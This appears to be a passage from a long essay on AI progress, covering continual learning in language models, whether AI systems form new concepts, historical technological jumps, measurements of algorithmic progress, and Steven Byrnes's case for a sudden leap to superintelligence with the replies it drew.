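Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0 and should return 2 when the cue is 1. With $\eta = 0.25$ and no fading, it moves to 1 after the first presentation of the pair, to 1.5 after the second and to 1.75 after the third. The surprise shrinks with each repetition, so the memory changes less each time.

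Titans handled texts of over two million tokens in its developers' tests. But its memory resets with each new text unless someone saves it, so Titans is mainly a better way to read very long texts. Test-time training becomes continual learning only if the changes it makes to the model carry over to later tasks.

*Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, extends the idea by treating a model as many parts that learn at different speeds. One part might change after every token, another after every thousand and a third after every million. The fast parts could pick up details of the current conversation while the slow ones kept what stayed useful.

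The next step is to move lessons from the fast parts to the slow ones. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes that a model alternate between two phases. While awake, it answers users and stores what it learns in its fast layers. While asleep, it adds new parameters to its slower layers and trains them to reproduce what the fast layers learned. It then practises on text it has generated itself, which the researchers compare to dreaming, according to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*. Adding parameters leaves the old knowledge in place, but the model gets bigger every time it sleeps. The researchers report good results on learning facts, learning from a few examples, reading long texts and continual learning. Unlike notes, these methods change $\theta$, but they are still far from standard in the leading models.

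### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that longer contexts and better notes will never amount to real continual learning if the weights stay fixed. He starts from a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. He imagines researchers training a transformer to predict the program's next move as the program improves from random to expert play, then fixing the transformer's weights and letting it play by itself. Byrnes thinks the transformer wouldn't keep improving for another ten million moves or find strategies it had never seen, though the original program might.

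The original program improves by changing its weights. To imitate that, the transformer would have to reproduce millions of these changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates for each token. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could find the program's learning method and run it. But training a transformer can only find what a transformer can compute, and Byrnes doesn't believe it can realistically run a whole second learning algorithm for millions of steps.

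Byrnes applies the same reasoning to science. His example is a model whose training text contained no linear algebra, with several linear algebra textbooks placed in its context window. The concepts build on one another, so understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first. A model with 100 layers has 100 sequential steps to work all this out before it writes its next token, and then it has to start again with the same weights. A student would be just as lost on the first day, but after a month of study her brain has changed and she can understand the books. He predicts that the model would fail at hard problems that go beyond the textbooks, though nobody has run this experiment.

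A commenter replied that a model can get around the limit on layers by putting what its last layer works out into words, which its first layer can read at the next step. Reinforcement learning could also train it to write the explanations it finds most useful. Byrnes answered that such notes just make the textbook longer, and that the model still has to understand all of it afresh for each token. The notes are a narrow channel, since a token chosen from 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the model's layers pass each other thousands of numbers. But mathematicians have also passed their subject to the next generation largely through writing, so a narrow channel may be enough if the reader can learn from it.

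Someone who accepts all this could still expect retraining to solve the problem. A model could work something out in its context window, and its developer could then train it on the results. Byrnes considers this consistent with his argument, because the learning would come from a program that updates the weights, which is what he says a real continual learner needs. He separately claims that language models can't invent useful new concepts and train them into themselves without outside help. When another commenter pointed to a recent system that seemed to make progress in mathematics in this way, he replied that time would tell.

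The narrower argument is convincing. Copying the behaviour of a system that learns doesn't give the copy a way to keep learning for years. It is less clear how much work requires such sustained learning. One commenter said that ten years ago the same reasoning would have convinced him that no transformer could do eight hours of programming on unfamiliar code. Byrnes thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks without learning anything new. If he is right, models can do a lot of valuable work before this limit matters.

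### What the gap costs

Patel thinks it already matters a lot. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten, and they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked.

Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. In June 2025, Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected much more data about those jobs.

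The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also points out that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. It argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. The evidence isn't that strong, because a company trains such a skill once and every copy of the model then has it. That could be worth paying for even if each copy could learn the skill alone.

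Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's case but thought some extra training with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for the podcast tasks, though companies hadn't made it easy to use. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own results and need more examples, but he saw both as differences of degree. He also thought other weaknesses held models back more in most jobs. In software, they were still failing at three-hour tasks because they got confused or used their tools badly.

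Greenblatt has been right about software so far. Since early 2025, METR's estimates of the length of tasks agents can do have risen from about one hour to at least 16, even though the agents' weights stayed fixed while they worked. But METR deliberately chose tasks that need little background, so they can't show whether an agent would become a better podcast editor after six months. Patel's complaint was about jobs where most of the useful knowledge is specific to one employer.

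### New concepts

Russell also wanted machines to invent concepts, like his robot that works out the idea of a double in backgammon. The clearest case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published a way to extract concepts from its network that were missing from human games. They showed four grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters then did better on similar positions. AlphaZero had therefore formed new ideas that experts could learn from. It did this by changing its weights over millions of games, in a small world with fixed rules.

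Language models have produced new results, but it is less clear that they have produced new concepts. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to repeatedly propose changes to a program and keeps the ones that score best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, which had been the fewest known since 1969. This improved on an old result using concepts mathematicians already had.

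Problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős have become a popular test for AI because many are easy to state and still open. They also show why verification matters. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had only found existing solutions in papers that the person who keeps a list of the problems didn't know about. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and a system called Aristotle produced a proof for problem 728 that the program Lean could check step by step. The proof was new but mostly used familiar ideas, and the mathematician Terence Tao noted that similar methods had already given similar results.

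OpenAI released far more in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, which leave little doubt about the reasoning as long as the formal statement matches the intended theorem. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for a special class of geometric objects. It would be a major result if correct.

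Lean can't detect whether a proof contains a valuable new idea. A new definition becomes a useful concept when other people use it to prove other things, which can take years. In March 2026 Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new ways of thinking about mathematics. The manuscripts are too recent to confirm or refute that.

The evidence from biology is weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Even if Claude deserves most of the credit, finding a previously unknown enzyme system doesn't by itself give biologists a new concept.

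By late 2026, machines had only part of the ability Russell called cumulative learning. Pretraining gave them concepts that people took thousands of years to develop, which was much more than he expected from this approach. They could also make some use of what happened earlier in a project. But they learned much less from their own experience than they could have, and the best evidence that a machine had formed new concepts still came from a board game.

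### A sudden solution or poor early versions

Patel expects that a solution would make models far more valuable, partly because they could share what they learn. If 100,000 copies each worked for a day and combined their lessons, the model would gain about 274 years of experience. Many copies would learn the same things, though, and combining so many changes could cause the forgetting that developers are trying to avoid.

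He doesn't expect the solution to arrive all at once. Companies compete to release improvements quickly, so he thinks people will see a broken early version first. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, he compared continual learning to learning within the context window, which GPT-3 could do in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and that the first company to make progress would not get far ahead of the others.

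One of the people behind AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, replied to Patel's earlier essay. He thought there was an even chance of a solution by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up research. He expected crude versions first, in which developers retrain a model weekly, and later daily, on data from its work.

Forgetting is one reason progress might look sudden. If an update teaches a model five useful things and spoils six, the model gets worse the longer it learns, and nobody will want to leave it running. A slightly better method that teaches six and spoils five would improve the model with every update, so a small technical change could make a large practical difference, as in Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear reactor. But models will probably reach the point where updates help more than they harm at different times in different kinds of work.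 Cursor's updates already seem to be past it for programming, where tests and users' reactions show fairly quickly what was worth learning.

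## How much single ideas have contributed

Either one large idea or many small ones could solve continual learning. The history of other technologies, and now of language models, offers some evidence about which is more common.

### Jumps in other technologies

To study sudden progress, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of graphs with abrupt changes. Its researchers then looked for historical data on anything each example might have improved, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge length and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled.

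AI Impacts counted 88 jumps across the 38 trends. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. Many of the jumps came from patchy records, where a new data point can easily be a century ahead of a best guess. When a researcher kept only the clear departures from a well-established trend, 20 jumps remained, 14 of them of more than a century. Those very large, clear jumps made up 14% of the progress in an average trend, so most progress came in other ways, even though the trends were picked because they looked sudden.

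Ten events caused the 14 jumps:

| Event | What jumped | What probably lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | building in stone on a huge scale |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | extending a land technology across an ocean |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | ship size | one engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | replacing the first cable, which had failed |
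| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | sacrificing accuracy and payload for range |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed across the Atlantic | aeroplanes gaining enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | bridge span | strong demand and a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per unit of weight | a new physical process and enormous spending |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of weapons across the Atlantic | rockets gaining enough range |
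| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | superconducting temperature | a new class of materials |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes these events but leaves open whether jumps come more from insights than from "turning known cranks of progress". By a rough count, a new idea was central to two of the ten, nuclear weapons and the superconductor, and important to a third, the bridge. Most of the others came from building a much bigger version of something that already existed, or from a known technology crossing a threshold.

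Ceramic superconductors are the best example of a jump from a new idea. The highest temperature at which any known material conducted electricity without resistance had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year, and physicists took the standard theory to rule out anything above roughly 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, which put it 26 years ahead of the trend. The larger jump came a year later, when follow-up work on that surprising discovery produced a related ceramic that superconducted above 90 kelvin, a gain equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

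The transatlantic flight of 1919 involved no new idea. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, and if it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Their range had improved gradually over those sixteen years. As Bostrom's scenario requires, the rest of the system was ready before the last missing ability, range, was good enough, but anyone who had plotted the range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

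AI Impacts found no jump from some very important ideas. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest fall began slightly before doctors were using it widely. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the current wave of deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition.

However, jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After 1987, the superconducting record rose about fourteen times as fast as before. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that somebody should check. It fits reasoning models, which brought a modest jump followed by faster progress.

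### How far to trust the count

The researchers looked for sudden cases and had no formal procedure for choosing them, so their count is only roughly an upper limit for similar technologies. It is also weak evidence about AI in particular, because only two of the trends concern AI, and the AlexNet trend had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison.

How far the steamship *Great Eastern* was ahead of its time depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend in ship size. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

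Some jumps, such as the one on ARC-AGI-1, look enormous mainly because earlier progress was so slow. The record height for a structure took seven thousand years to rise from five metres to thirteen, so a 62-metre pyramid was bound to count as many centuries of progress at the earlier rate.

Jumps were also much more common in trends for single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all the other trends. For a short message, the first transatlantic telegraph was a jump equal to about two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But it transmitted words so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

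### Measuring better methods

In AI, researchers can measure the contribution of a single idea more directly, by how much computing power it saves. Suppose that training a model to a certain loss takes $10^{22}$ operations, and that a new method reaches the same loss with $5 \times 10^{21}$. Researchers call this a compute-equivalent gain of two. The developer can train an equally good model with half the computing power, or use the original $10^{22}$ operations to train a model that would have needed $2 \times 10^{22}$ with the old method.

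A method that has the same effect as doubling computing power doesn't do much by itself. By the corrected version of the Chinchilla formula, it removes about 12% of the loss that better training could still remove, a reduction of about 0.02 for a model like Chinchilla. Ten such methods, if they combined perfectly, would equal a 1,024-fold increase in computing power and remove about 70% of that loss.

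In older fields, improvements like these mostly came in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites an earlier review by Grace of several areas, including chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, and that progress was usually fairly smooth over several years. She warned that these areas had probably improved faster than average, since people tend to measure what is improving quickly.

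For language models, the best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which methods make a model's size and training text count for more each year:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{a(Y-Y_0)} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

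$N$ and $D$ again stand for parameters and training tokens, $Y$ is the year, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and the constants $a$ and $b$ are the rates of improvement. Computing power is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two rates can be added together. If better methods double both the effective size of a model and the effective amount of training text every 16 months, they double effective computing power every eight months.

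Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They also found that larger budgets had contributed even more than better methods.

Later figures from Epoch AI, where several of them worked, are similar. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* says that new training techniques and better data cut the cost of developing models about threefold each year, or by half every seven and a half months. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which needed a tenth of the computing power of the next best open model. Epoch AI credits three techniques: a way to use less memory for earlier text, a better way to activate only part of the network for each token, and training the model to predict several tokens at once.

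Epoch AI researchers have also estimated that the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would have. Computing power for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and better methods make it about three times as effective each year, so effective computing power grows about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 11 months, near the middle of the 6 to 18 months estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

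None of these yearly rates shows whether the gains came from a few ideas or from hundreds. Ho and colleagues' formula contains only the date, so it would give much the same result whether one method produced all the gains or a thousand each contributed a little.

### One change that outweighs the rest

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular methods. They trained small transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed. Nearly every modern component reduced that requirement by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, since the separate gains, including the move to the transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9.

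That is far smaller than the factor of 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues take from Ho and colleagues' work. Most of the difference seems to come from methods that help more as models get larger. The most important is the switch from the LSTM, the standard network for text before 2017, to the transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size set of numbers, whereas a transformer can access each earlier token directly.

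The researchers trained both designs at several sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to the budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77, and at the budgets of 2023 the whole reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Doublings | Share of doublings |
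|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Other methods they counted | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The shares refer to doublings because the gains multiply. On these figures, one idea accounts for almost three quarters of the doublings. The next largest item, the correction that led to Chinchilla, is not an insight into intelligence. Ho and colleagues had estimated its gain at a factor of two to four.

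The numbers in the table are consistent with one another, but the comparison with the factor of 22,000 is less reliable. Gundlach and colleagues say their total leaves only a factor of 6.5 to explain. But halving every eight months produces a factor of 22,000 in about nine and a half years, while their total covers eleven. Eleven years at that rate would produce a factor of more than 90,000, leaving nearly 30 unexplained. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small improvements could account for some of the gap. So could errors in Ho and colleagues' estimate, which one critic says is about ten times too high.

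The factor of 352 also comes from a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. A small error in the slope of either curve grows as the curve is extended. The two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25%. But hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap between them and transformers.

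The study also covers only pretraining up to 2023. It leaves out reinforcement learning, agents and most work on data, where smaller contributions may add up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, gives an example. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing power to train GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has since matched its results on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The writer, who admits to having no experience of training language models, guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, faster software 2.5 and better data 8. If this rough split is close to right, the largest contribution came from choosing better text.

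### A sudden idea with a gradual payoff

The transformer is probably the best candidate for a conceptual breakthrough since Russell and Bostrom began writing about such breakthroughs, but it too had a weaker predecessor. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues used a technique called attention, which let a translation network use the words of the original sentence as it produced the translation. The transformer, introduced in 2017, kept attention and dropped the part of the network that read one token at a time.

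At 2017 budgets, the roughly 77-fold gain equaled about three years of growth in computing power at 4.1 times a year. If other methods were also improving threefold a year, the gain equaled about 21 months of combined progress. Both estimates are larger than the jump from reasoning models and far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years.

But most of the transformer's benefit came after its introduction. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as computing budgets grow, which implies that it slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power. This would happen even if nobody improved the transformer. A graph of "algorithmic progress" measured against an LSTM can therefore rise smoothly for years because of one existing idea, even though methods may not be improving relative to an ordinary transformer.

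This makes it hard to say how much of the progress came from a breakthrough and how much from scale. The transformer would have been a modest improvement without the extra computing power, which would have achieved much less without the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a scale of about $10^{16}$ operations, all the algorithmic progress of the period amounted to a factor of perhaps 20, less than the factor of 32 that a decade of Moore's law gives for hardware.

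*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that past improvements in algorithms have mostly favoured large models, and that it is therefore a mistake to treat a better algorithm as a multiplier that works at any scale, as forecasts of a sudden leap often do. In the paper's extreme case, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough computing power to use them, so a new idea would do little until its owner had built more data centres.

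However, by the same reasoning, a late discovery is more dangerous than an early one. Suppose that researchers had kept building larger LSTMs until 2023 and only then found the transformer. The data centres would already have existed, so the switch would have had the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 350 at once, which is a little over four years of growth. Bostrom calls this a hardware overhang. The example is somewhat artificial, since LSTMs process tokens one after another and would have made poor use of so many chips. An idea with a similar advantage today could still improve AI much faster than the transformer did, because its inventors could apply it to a very large model within months.

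A breakthrough could be hard to notice at first. A method that helps mostly at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the existing one, and a laboratory would have to spend a lot of money to find out otherwise. This makes the usual story of a sudden leap by a small secret team less plausible. It also means a large company could go from doubting an idea to using it in its best model with little visible progress in between.

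### Who was right in 2008?

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that perhaps ten insights separated AI from human level, or possibly only one or two important ones. Hanson expected thousands of small insights and a few larger ones. In 2023 a contributor to the forum LessWrong went through roughly 700 pages of the debate and related material and scored the predictions that the evidence could settle by then, asking for each one whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

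Yudkowsky won on Cyc, the hand-built store of knowledge that Hanson admired, because language models have not needed it. He also won, less decisively, with his prediction that ordinary AI would come before computer copies of human brains. Hanson won with his prediction that AI systems would come to resemble one another and share improvements, since a better transformer helps with speech, pictures and text. He also won on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, but the advances since then have needed enormous amounts of hardware.

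The number of insights was harder to score. The assessment leaned towards Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in many small ways. But it judged Yudkowsky closer to right if "few insights" means a simple design that can do many things. Overall, it put Hanson slightly ahead on a small number of predictions.

Several readers disagreed. One objected that the central idea of the transformer is very simple, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in having far more computing power and the engineering needed to use it. He bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two real insights beyond GPT-3. Less than two years after GPT-4's release, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4 on MMLU. V3 used the three techniques that Epoch AI lists and several of the small improvements that Gundlach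 and colleagues tested, so whether he was right depends on which of these count as real insights.

Another reader proposed a time-travel test much like the one Hanson had applied to Engelbart. The reader thought researchers in 2008 might well have invented the transformer if they had been sent modern chips. But the reader also thought that, given only the transformer paper and some later research, those researchers would have got far with the hardware they had, or with more of it once they knew it was worth buying.

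Gundlach and colleagues' results cast doubt on the first half of that claim about the papers. A good desktop computer of 2008 could do $10^{16}$ operations in a few days, and at that scale the later methods give about a 20-fold gain. The second half is more convincing. A rich company that learned that transformers keep improving with size would have known where to spend its money ten years early, and that may have been the most valuable information in the papers.

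Other readers thought the assessment was too lenient on Hanson. He had expected general ability to need many separate modules and a lot of knowledge entered by hand, and on that view something like GPT-3 should not have worked. The objection is strong because, although Hanson was right that AI would need a huge amount of human knowledge, one fairly uniform network absorbed it from text.

Yudkowsky had made this argument himself in 2021. He thought reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was, because simple designs began to generalise sooner than even he had expected. The 2023 assessment found no clear prediction of this in the debate. Yudkowsky had said that a human-level system would be able to learn many different jobs, but that is a claim about the system's breadth, not the simplicity of its design.

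He also admitted he was surprised by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He had expected rapid progress to require an AI that rewrote itself, but it came without one. He concluded that AI might spend some time at an interesting level short of superintelligence before any takeoff.

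## Who still expects a jump from a new idea

Most people who work on AI safety (over 95%, by Steven Byrnes's estimate) now expect language models to develop into human-level AI and then surpass it without a radically new idea. Byrnes, who argued that a model with fixed weights can't keep learning for years, is one of the exceptions. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the fullest recent case that one breakthrough will lead to a sudden leap.

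### The argument from the cortex

Byrnes thinks that human intelligence depends on a fairly simple method, that language models don't have it, and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts with no knowledge. The human genome is too small to hold a very long design, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

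Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful kind of AI is still undiscovered. Anyone with a correct and complete theory of the cortex could write a program that did everything a cortex does, but nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories contradict one another, and the programs that researchers have based on them do nothing very useful.

Byrnes argues from the brain, as Yudkowsky had, but adds a reason why a brain-like system would need little more work to become superhuman once it was useful. A language model picks up human abilities quickly by imitating human text, so it becomes useful long before it can do everything a person can. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. It would attract little interest until it could do things that language models can't, and by then its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They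 could then improve it by adding more artificial neurons, running them faster, and letting copies share what they learned. If they got stuck, they could draw on about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which Byrnes calls a "neuroscience overhang".

Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. He thinks this stage would last two years at most, which is enough time for fifteen people to do 30 person-years of work. AI 2027, the scenario of very fast progress, allows millions of person-years for the same stage. At Byrnes's lower limit, a single training run would produce both the first impressive system and the first superintelligent one, perhaps in the same week.

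He expects the training to need less than a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and a thousandth of that is $2 \times 10^{22}$. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about $10^{15}$ operations a second, would need about 23 days:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{22}}{10 \times 10^{15}} = 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 23 \text{ days}$$

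Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that, so Byrnes still thinks a small team could build human-level AI, a possibility most of the field has stopped worrying about.

The jump Byrnes expects doesn't depend on AI improving itself. In Bostrom's terms, he expects recalcitrance to be so low after the breakthrough that ordinary human effort would be enough to produce the jump. He thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized the feedback loop, because an AI that is good enough at research to speed up its own development would already be good at everything else. He says all this is probably 5 to 25 years away, "but who knows".

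### Four objections

The first objection, from Christiano, is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where a lot of money can be made. But he points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

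He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize. Nobody had proved it when he wrote, but that didn't mean the proof had to be complicated. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) has since reported that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof in November 2026. A claim this big needs confirmation from mathematicians. If it holds up, it would partly support Byrnes's argument, because the problem had resisted everyone for 167 years. It would also raise doubts about his expectation that language models will remain ordinary research tools.

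Byrnes also rejects the objection that language models will reach superintelligence before any other approach gets going. He thinks that no training or software developers add will ever let them start a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He doesn't argue for this in the essay, and says that we will probably find out soon. In early 2026 he admitted that language models could do more than he would have predicted if forced to guess, but he still thought they struggled with problems unlike anything in their training data.

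Some people accept that a new approach is coming but expect it to be just another variety of machine learning. Byrnes replies that varieties can differ enormously. LSTMs and transformers need very different amounts of computing power to reach the same loss, and he expects a bigger difference with the new approach.

The last objection is that language models will discover the new approach themselves, making it one more step in a continuous process of AI improving AI. Byrnes doubts they will do more than help. If they do find it, he says he isn't sure he cares, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. That is reasonable for someone who wants to prepare for the new kind of AI, but it leaves open how suddenly it would arrive if AIs were already doing AI research.

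The cortex shows that an efficient way to learn exists, but understanding it may take more than one insight, and researchers may already have most of it. One reader of the essay cites Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning and thinks that AI models have already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader adds that several rival designs now do about as well as the transformer. This might mean that they all face the same limit, and that most gains come from scale rather than design.

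### Would a weaker version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Byrnes in the comments that before anyone has the complete version of a powerful new method, somebody will have a worse one. Developers could combine the worse version with language models, so its early gains might just continue the existing trend or make it somewhat steeper. This is close to Christiano's argument for gradual progress, which Greenblatt thinks applies to any kind of AI.

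He doesn't think a simple core makes progress quick. A 30-page guide could explain most of what matters about modern language models, but getting from the basic idea to the current models took many years of research. He also sees no reason why a brain-like system couldn't learn partly by imitation. People don't imitate on the scale that language models do, but developers could add a lot of imitation to such a system, which would make it useful earlier and at a lower level of ability.

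Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks him to explain. If a module installed in her brain instead made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up, Byrnes thinks she would learn less, because she would sound as if she understood when she didn't. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from one another in ways they aren't aware of, and that the question is whether developers can find some way to use human data, not whether the brain's own method would use it directly.

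The two also draw different lessons from Go. Byrnes compares today's language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played decently but used the wrong approach. Greenblatt points out that Go programs took many years to get from beginner to champion. He estimates that even with AlphaZero's method, going from a skilled player to one far better than any human took roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If language models are like the older Go programs, they should be able to do a large share of human work before the new approach overtakes them, which doesn't match the future Byrnes describes.

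How long a 300-fold increase in computing power takes depends on where it starts. If the first human-level version already uses all the computing power its developer can get, and that supply grows about fourfold a year, as it has for notable models, an increase of 30 to 300 times takes roughly two and a half to four years. But if the first version needs only $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, as Byrnes expects, 300 times as much is $6 \times 10^{24}$. That is less than a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, so a large company could start the training run right away.

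So Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree mainly about how efficient the first human-level version will be. Greenblatt expects it to be very wasteful, because a company with a huge data centre can get a poor version of a method to work long before anyone can run it cheaply. He thinks someone will automate big parts of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Byrnes expects researchers to make the method efficient while it is still obscure and they are testing it on small problems. Past breakthroughs partly support both views. AlexNet was trained on two gaming graphics cards and the first transformers on only eight chips, so new ideas do tend to start small. But such networks were nowhere near human level until other people had spent years making them larger.

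Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful in itself. If the brain's method combines, say, 20 innovations, an AI with only some of them should already be useful. Byrnes replied that it might be, but not good enough to do anything that language models can't. A third reader made what may be the best argument for a leap. Inventors developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Similarly, researchers who copy the brain may find its parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved.

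Greenblatt gave Byrnes's scenario about a 3% chance, taking it to mean that a small team with at most 32 H100 chips' worth of computing power goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He thought a smaller jump was much more likely. He gave about a 10% chance that a new idea would produce a jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI could fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that this would happen before AI was far beyond human level. He thought people in AI safety somewhat underrated this possibility. A two-year jump would be larger than the one from reasoning models, but only a fifth of what AI Impacts calls substantial.

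Bostrom, too, still thinks a leap is possible. In 2025 he said that one key insight might suffice, though he thought a longer path was more likely. This is close to what he wrote in 2014, but the overhangs have changed. He had imagined a machine that learns to read and then gets through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Language models have already read much of what people have written, so a new method would gain less from reading it. The hardware overhang is much larger, because companies have built enormous data centres that a new method might be able to use at once.

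### People who expect new ideas but no leap

Several well-known researchers say that AI needs new ideas, but most of them expect those ideas to take effect gradually or don't say how sudden the effects will be. Even so, journalists often group them with people who expect a sudden breakthrough.

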